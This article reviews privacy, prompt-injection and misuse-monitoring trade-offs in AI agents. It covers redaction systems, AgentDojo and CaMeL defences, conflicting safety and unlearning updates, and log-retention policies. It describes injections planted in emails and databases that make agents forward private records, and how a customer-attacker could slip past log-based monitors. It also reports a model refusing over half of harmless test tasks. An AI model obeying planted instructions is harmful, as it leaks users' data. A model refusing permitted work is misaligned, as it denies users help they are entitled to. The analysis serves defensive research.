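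This is better evidence for the claim than the ranking of models, but all three models began by leaking between 42% and 54% of the protected facts. A model that leaks that much can improve by withholding information that no task could need. As with tightening a filter's threshold, preventing the last few percentage points of leakage is likely to reduce usefulness more, and the experiment didn't include a model that already withheld 98% of the facts.

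### Hiding details from the model itself

So far, the woman's agent could read everything about her. If it runs on a company's servers, she has disclosed her records to that company before the clinic asks anything. She could instead remove private details from her prompt, replace them with invented ones, or make them more general. For example, she could leave out her blood thinner, name a different drug, or write "a medicine that affects bleeding".

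In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how removing sensitive information from prompts affects the quality of a model's answers. They took 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements, removed one statement at a time, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer both versions. A reward model then scored the answers. The drop in scores depended heavily on the task.

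| Type of task | Detail removed | Change in the answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specific job | Relationships and contacts | −14.25 |
| Personal conversation or support | Health | −5.78 |
| Personal conversation or support | Relationships and contacts | −2.07 |
| Analysis and reasoning | Health | +0.12 |
| Carrying out a specific job | Health | +0.19 |
| Looking up information | Finances | +0.56 |

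These are points on the reward model's scale, not percentages. The pattern makes sense because an assistant needs to know about someone's sister-in-law to write to her. It can usually explain compound interest without knowing the user's salary, so leaving the salary out protects the user's privacy without making the answer less useful.

The small gains are weak evidence that removing a detail improves an answer. The 384 prompts contain 1,920 sensitive statements. If these had the same mix of topics as Liu and colleagues' full collection, only about 60 would concern health, or about ten for each type of task. With so few, one or two unusual answers could turn a gain into a loss.

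Replacing personal details with invented ones works better than removing them for some tasks and much worse for others. When the user wanted a specific job done, replacing health details lowered the score by about 14 points more than removing them did, because the model worked from a false diagnosis. In personal conversations, replacing health details scored 1.64 points higher than removing them, because an invented condition still prompts a sympathetic reply. Replacement also did slightly better for financial details in problem-solving, where the model can demonstrate the right calculation with a made-up figure.

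Removing a detail also fails to protect privacy if the remaining text reveals it. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who deletes "I am a student" but leaves in a description of their studying. A tool that measured privacy by counting deleted statements would still count this as an improvement.

### Splitting the work between two models

A small model on the user's own computer can do the redacting. In Liu and colleagues' system, a model called Veilmind-4B lists the sensitive statements in a prompt, decides whether to keep, remove or replace each one, and sends the edited prompt to a larger remote model, so the company running that model never sees the details that were removed. Veilmind then restores the private details in the answer.

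In one example, a user asks for the most scenic drive from Belgrade to Rome. Veilmind sends a request for the most interesting way to travel from a city in the Balkans to a city in Italy. The remote model recommends an overnight ferry from Dubrovnik to Bari, and Veilmind turns this into a driving route from Belgrade that includes the crossing. The answer received full marks for usefulness, even though the edited prompt had dropped the word "drive" and the directions wrongly send the user across the Strait of Otranto, well south of both ports. The small model made this error while filling in details that the large model never saw.

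Liu and colleagues compared their system with two earlier ones, Papillon and PUFT, on 200 prompts. Papillon uses a local model to write a safer query and combine the answers, while PUFT rewrites a prompt to keep only what the task needs. The team used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to judge whether each final answer was at least as good as the answer to the unedited prompt.

| System | Answers at least as good | Sensitive statements still sent |
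|---|---|---|
| Papillon, optimised version | 24.0% | 32.3% |
| Veilmind-4B, privacy mode | 66.0% | 40.5% |
| PUFT, dynamic version | 48.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, privacy mode | 65.5% | 52.6% |
| PUFT, static version | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| Veilmind-4B, utility mode | 87.0% | 72.8% |

Veilmind's two modes allow a small test of how stricter privacy affects usefulness within one system. Switching from utility mode to privacy mode cut the share of sensitive statements sent by 32 percentage points and the share of good answers by 21, so each one-point drop in sensitive statements came with a drop of about 0.65 points in good answers. On a second set of prompts, the drop was 0.55 points. The system became less useful when its developers made it stricter, which the comparison of agents did not show.

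Liu and colleagues made Veilmind by training Qwen3-4B, and compared it with the untrained model running the same steps. In privacy mode, training lowered the share of sensitive statements sent by 12 points with no loss of utility, so better methods can improve the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. Putting the removed details back afterwards also helps. Without that step, the untrained model's share of good answers fell from 65.5% to 62.0%, and it sent the same number of sensitive statements.

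Even in privacy mode, Veilmind sent two in five sensitive statements, more than Papillon did. The judge also wrote the examples Veilmind learned from, so it may favour Veilmind's style of answer.

### Instructions hidden in the data

An outsider can also use prompt injection, for example by adding a line to the clinic's confirmation email that tells the agent to forward the woman's records.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built the test that most work on this attack uses. It has 97 tasks in a simulated office, chat service, bank and travel agency. Pairing the tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security cases. Researchers report three measures:

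- benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it
- utility under attack, the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects
- attack success, the share of security cases in which the attacker gets what he wanted

Ordinary code checks what happened in the simulated accounts. A language model would be a risky judge, because a planted instruction that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

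Attack success means little unless we also know how many tasks the agent completes with and without attacks. *CT0* (2026) tested guards that inspect what an agent's tools return and the changes the agent proposes to make. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 of 32 tasks, and attacks succeeded in 16 of 64 cases. One guard cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13. Another did better on both counts, with 2 successful attacks and 22 completed tasks. A guard that matched fixed text patterns stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard.

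A guard can make any task fail, but it helps the user only when someone attacks. If one task in a thousand contained a planted instruction, the first guard would make about 1,700 tasks fail for each attack it stopped, and the second about 140.

Some defences make agents more useful. Debenedetti and colleagues found that several simple ones, such as repeating the user's request after each tool's output, raised GPT-4o's utility when it was not under attack, presumably because they kept its attention on the task. A detector that stopped the agent whenever it detected a possible injection lowered utility a lot because of false positives. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), training the small model Llama 3.1 8B to follow its standing instructions cut attack success from 4.2% to 0.9% and raised utility under attack from 24.8% to 31.8%. More training cut attack success to zero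 but lowered utility under attack to 28.2%. The margins of error for utility overlap, so neither change in utility is certain.

### Making the plan before reading the data

A stronger defence is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything an outsider wrote. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version in which the agent first chose the tools it would need and lost access to the rest. Attack success fell to 7.5%. But an agent that must email the clinic can still email a stranger, because both actions use the same tool. In 17% of cases, the task needed the tools the attacker wanted, so the method couldn't help.

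CaMeL, which some of AgentDojo's creators published with others in 2025, fixes the whole plan. For the appointment, it would work like this:

1. A "privileged" model reads only the woman's request and writes a short program: open the clinic's email, extract the times on offer, choose one that fits her calendar and reply.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the times.
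3. An interpreter runs the program. It tracks where each piece of data came from and checks security rules before each use of a tool. A rule could forbid sending medical records to an address found in an email.

A planted instruction can't add a step, because the model that writes the steps never receives it. The instruction can still corrupt the data, for instance by giving a false time, so CaMeL also needs the rules.

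The same separation makes the agent less flexible. If the clinic's email asks the patient to fill in a form before booking, an ordinary agent can open the form, but CaMeL's program has no step for this unless the privileged model included one in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, traced most of CaMeL's failed tasks to plans fixed too early. In other failed tasks, a helper agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued as normal.

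Estimates of the loss differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as performing comparably to undefended agents on AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a much larger loss on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialists. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The loss was probably smaller for these two because better models write programs that anticipate more of what can happen.

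### When agents instruct other agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in the protection. When one agent passes a summary to another, the second agent treats the whole message as a trusted request, including any planted instruction left in the summary. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague. Although every agent was running CaMeL, the last one in the chain followed an instruction planted in the database and also emailed the details to an outside address.

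The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It lowered task completion on the maintenance tasks by an average of 3.2 points beyond the loss from CaMeL, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. Most of the total loss therefore comes from CaMeL itself.

*AgentSys* (2026) tries to keep agents flexible by organising their memory into separate levels. Its published averages suggest a loss of about 3 points across six models on AgentDojo without attacks, but they give the 16 banking tasks as much total weight as the 40 office tasks. Weighting every task equally gives a loss of about 5 points.

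| Model | Tasks completed of 97, undefended | With AgentSys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66 | 64 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86 | 79 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38 | 21 |

Changes of a few tasks could be due to chance. The two largest losses probably aren't, and they occurred in the weakest model and the newest one, so a more capable model doesn't reliably lose less usefulness from this defence.

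### What the strongest models gain

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured attack success on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks on each model. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. CaMeL cut both rates to 0.5% or less and multi-CaMeL cut them to zero, which is a large gain in protection for the tasks these two models lost.

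Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an attack success rate of 2.1%, but it completed only 28% of ordinary tasks. It may often have been too weak to do what the attacker wanted. Claude Fable 5's rate was 1.5%. Its usefulness on this test is hard to judge, because Peters-Gill and colleagues report that it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks but also that it completed 69% of them without CaMeL. The refusals may come from a different set-up, or the model may have finished some tasks after first refusing. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it recognised the test as one about attacks and was more cautious than it would be in ordinary use.

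No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so on this test CaMeL could only make the model less useful. But fixed tests overstate protection because real attackers adapt to the model and its defences. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers got past every frontier model. A developer who adds CaMeL to GPT-5.5 gives up some completed tasks for protection that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. This test can't measure the value of that protection because the attack success rate was already zero without it.

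## Does strengthening one protection weaken another?

The evidence so far comes mostly from tests of one protection at a time, but deployed models usually have several. Two protections can conflict when they change the same weights. A privacy update, for instance, can undo some of the safety training. They can also conflict when one needs information that the other hides or deletes. For example, monitoring for misuse requires logs, which some customers don't want anyone to keep.

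### When one update undoes another

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse harmful requests, and a patient then asks the developer to remove her records from it. Unlearning the records changes the same weights that produce the refusals, and it directly preserves those refusals only if the developer includes examples of them in the text used to maintain the model's other behavior.

In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how often such updates conflict. They trained six small chat models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on facts about TOFU's invented authors, so that there was something to unlearn. They then applied two defences to each model in turn, each aimed at a different risk.

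| Risk | Defences | How the team scored the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | DPO, which trains on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, and CAT, which trains against small disturbances in the numbers that represent a prompt | Share of 404 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer |
| Privacy | The unlearning methods NPO and RMU | How much of the text to be forgotten the model could still predict |
| Fairness | Unbias, which unlearns stereotypes, and TV, which trains a more biased copy of the model and subtracts the difference | How far the model's preference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was from an even split |

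Every ordered pair of defences with different aims, on six models, gives 144 combinations. If $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scores for the first risk before any defence, after the first defence and after both, the relative regression rate is

$$\text{RRR}=\frac{S_2-S_1}{S_0-S_1}.$$

A value of 0 means the first defence kept its whole gain, and 1 means it lost all of it. A negative value means the second defence reduced the first risk further.

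Meng and colleagues count a conflict whenever adding a second defence reduces the risk it targets but raises the risk targeted by the first, however slightly. They found conflicts in 30 of the 48 combinations that began with fairness, 18 of the 48 that began with safety and 9 of the 48 that began with privacy, 57 in all. Some were trivial. On the larger Gemma model, for example, adding RMU after DPO raised the share of harmful answers from 26.7% to 27.1%, little more than one prompt in 404. According to their published figures, 31 of the 57 conflicts reversed at least a tenth of the first defence's gain, and ten reversed at least half.

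The worst order was applying CAT after a fairness defence, which brought back some bias on all six models. After Unbias, CAT reversed 30% to 72% of the improvement. CAT on its own also cut leakage by more than half on every model, although it isn't a privacy defence. CAT may partly overwrite whatever the model learned most recently, whether fairness training or the invented authors, which would explain both effects.

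Adding a privacy defence weakened an earlier safety defence in 9 of 24 combinations, reversing up to 70% of the safety gain. Adding a safety defence weakened an earlier privacy defence in 8 of 24, but never reversed more than 5.3% of the privacy gain. The privacy gains were so large that losing even a small percentage can matter. When CAT followed NPO on the larger Qwen model, leakage more than doubled, from 3.1% to 6.7%, although this reversed only 4.5% of the original gain.

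In the other 15 combinations of safety followed by privacy, the second defence made the model even safer. Adding NPO after DPO reversed 70% of DPO's safety gain on the smaller Gemma model, but on the larger one it cut harmful answers from 26.7% to 14.4%. Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these results might change in another run. Developers can't predict whether two defences will conflict just from knowing which ones they are, so they have to test the combination on the specific model.

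In all 144 combinations, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within about 3 points of the undefended model's, so a test of general knowledge would have missed the damage. The stable scores rule out a general collapse in ability, which could have changed every risk score at once. But they don't show that the models stayed equally useful, because MMLU can't detect over-refusal.

### Pushing in opposite directions

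Meng and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' internal activity. For safety, they averaged the activations produced by harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and treated the difference as a direction associated with risk. They then measured how far the first defence had moved the model along that direction ($a$) and how far the second moved it ($b$). Their summary across examples and layers is

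$$\frac{\sum ab}{\sum a^2},$$

which would be −1 if the second update exactly cancelled the first along that direction. To check that this movement mattered, they put the activations back where they had been before the defence, and kept only the layers where doing so made the model lean towards riskier output.

The study covered 11 selected cases. The value was negative in all eight where the earlier protection weakened and positive in the three where it didn't. It didn't predict the size of the loss. The case that lost 70% of its safety gain had a value of −0.05, while one that lost 4.5% of its privacy gain had a value of −1.32. Opposing pushes are a plausible cause of these conflicts, but 11 hand-picked cases aren't enough to establish that such pushes explain most of the conflicts.

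The proposed remedy penalises changes made while training the second defence if they work against the first along these directions. It doesn't directly restrict other changes. In six conflicts, this removed the loss of earlier protection and kept about 97% or more of the second defence's gain. All six were among the 11 cases the remedy was based on, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

The remedy also requires training on examples of the first risk. If the first defence was unlearning, those examples are the text that the model was supposed to unlearn. A company that had promised to delete a patient's records could hardly keep a copy for this training.

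### Why a monitor wants to keep the logs

Monitoring for misuse creates the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Suppose a monitor gives each request a suspicion score, with harmless requests following N(0,1) and an attacker's disguised requests following N(0.2,1). To catch 95% of the attacker's requests one at a time, the monitor must flag about 93% of harmless requests. If it instead averages 400 independent scores from each account, the standard deviation falls twentyfold, which puts the attacker's expected average four standard deviations above an ordinary user's. The monitor can now catch 95% of these attackers while flagging only 0.9% of harmless accounts.

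This monitor would need to keep only the scores. A company also has to keep the text if it wants to reread old requests when a later one makes them look suspicious.

Anthropic used a similar argument to justify its 30-day storage rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing stolen login keys as one of its concerns. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that a thief's requests can look ordinary when viewed one at a time. Anthropic's September threat report also describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. These are good reasons to store data for some time, but Help Net Security notes that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular.

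### What the 30-day rule cost

Stored conversations are a privacy risk even if the company never misuses them. Under the June rule, a small group of Anthropic reviewers could read flagged conversations, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years.

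Thieves and courts can also obtain stored data. According to the same article, a court in The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero retention were unaffected because it never had their data.

The rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had already signed, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. The DeepLearning.AI article reports, without giving a number, that many businesses then declined to use Fable 5. *Zero, with an asterisk*, a weaker second-hand account, says that the day after the model launched, Microsoft told its employees not to use it for work. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

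ARC Prize, which tests models on abstract puzzles, keeps some puzzles private so that developers can't train on them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that it also declined to run this private test set on Fable 5, because it requires a zero-retention agreement from every provider it tests. A measure meant to make the model safer had therefore made it harder for outsiders to find out what the model could do.

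### Anthropic's second answer

In September Anthropic began offering eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models for their own internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the offer as temporary and says the company may withdraw it. The filters still check each request as it arrives, but Anthropic can't review these customers' conversations later. The customers regained privacy and access, and Anthropic gave up some of its ability to detect attacks spread over many requests.

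Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system in which customers hold the logs, is supposed to restore that ability while preserving privacy. The customer must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. If the software finds a possible attack, it alerts both Anthropic and the customer, but Anthropic can't open the conversations.

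The alert is a "Safety Case", which lists the type of harm and the transcripts involved but contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that customers using Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service still had to wait.

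CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic as promising "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". That overstates the protection, because a copy of the data exists for 30 days, even if the customer controls it, whereas real zero retention leaves nothing to steal or subpoena. Anthropic's software also has to read the data, although its staff can't.

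It is also unclear how much misuse the new system catches. Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor the coverage of the November launch gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The design should work well against someone who steals a customer's key, because the customer wants to stop the thief and knows what its own normal use looks like. It looks weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then receives the alert and Anthropic can't read the transcripts to check his explanation.

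The customer now has to spend time reviewing false alarms. Anthropic's self-assessment monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. At that rate, a bank whose staff held 100,000 harmless conversations with the model each day would have 1,000 false alarms to review daily. The actual rate may be far lower, but the bank would want to know it before hiring reviewers.

### OpenAI's choice

OpenAI continued to offer zero retention on its most capable models to eligible business customers, except that it keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report apparent cases. Ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions never had zero retention, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

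OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, and acknowledges that its safety checks under zero retention judge each interaction separately. Anthropic's June rule gave up customers' privacy to look for those risks, while OpenAI accepted weaker detection to keep that privacy.

Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's planned counterpart to Anthropic's system, would keep the data on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under keys that the customer controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Metz reports that by November OpenAI was also testing a way to hide prompts from itself even while its models process them. That would give customers more privacy than either storage scheme, but any check for misuse would have to run inside the hidden process.

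### What to report together

Meng and colleagues' results for the smaller Gemma model show how much a report on one protection can leave out. They published MMLU scores only for the original model and the models with both defences.

| Defences applied | Harmful prompts answered harmfully | Text to be forgotten that leaks | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 98.4% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 40.5% | 97.6% | – |
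| DPO, then NPO | 51.9% | 5.1% | 56.1% |
| NPO | 80.8% | 3.1% | – |
| NPO, then DPO | 60.8% | 3.1% | 56.5% |

A team that added NPO to handle a deletion request would see leakage fall from 97.6% to 5.1%, with general knowledge almost unchanged from the original model. The team could truthfully report success, but it would miss the 11-point rise in harmful answers unless someone reran the safety test.

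The opposite order, NPO then DPO, causes no conflict by Meng and colleagues' definition, because DPO doesn't bring back any leakage. But the final model answers more harmful prompts than the original did, because NPO raised the rate to 80.8% and DPO reversed only part of the rise. The relative regression rate doesn't capture this because it measures only the risk that the first defence was meant to reduce. Developers should therefore compare every risk in the final model with both the original model and the version just before the latest update.

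For a product on sale, they should also report how many harmless requests the model refuses, how long the company keeps users' conversations, and who can read them. The leakage column covers only training text, so it would be the same whether a company deleted every prompt immediately or kept them all for 30 days. Anthropic has described who holds the logs under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers still need to know what share of multi-request attacks the system catches, and how that compares with the share caught under the storage rule it replaces.
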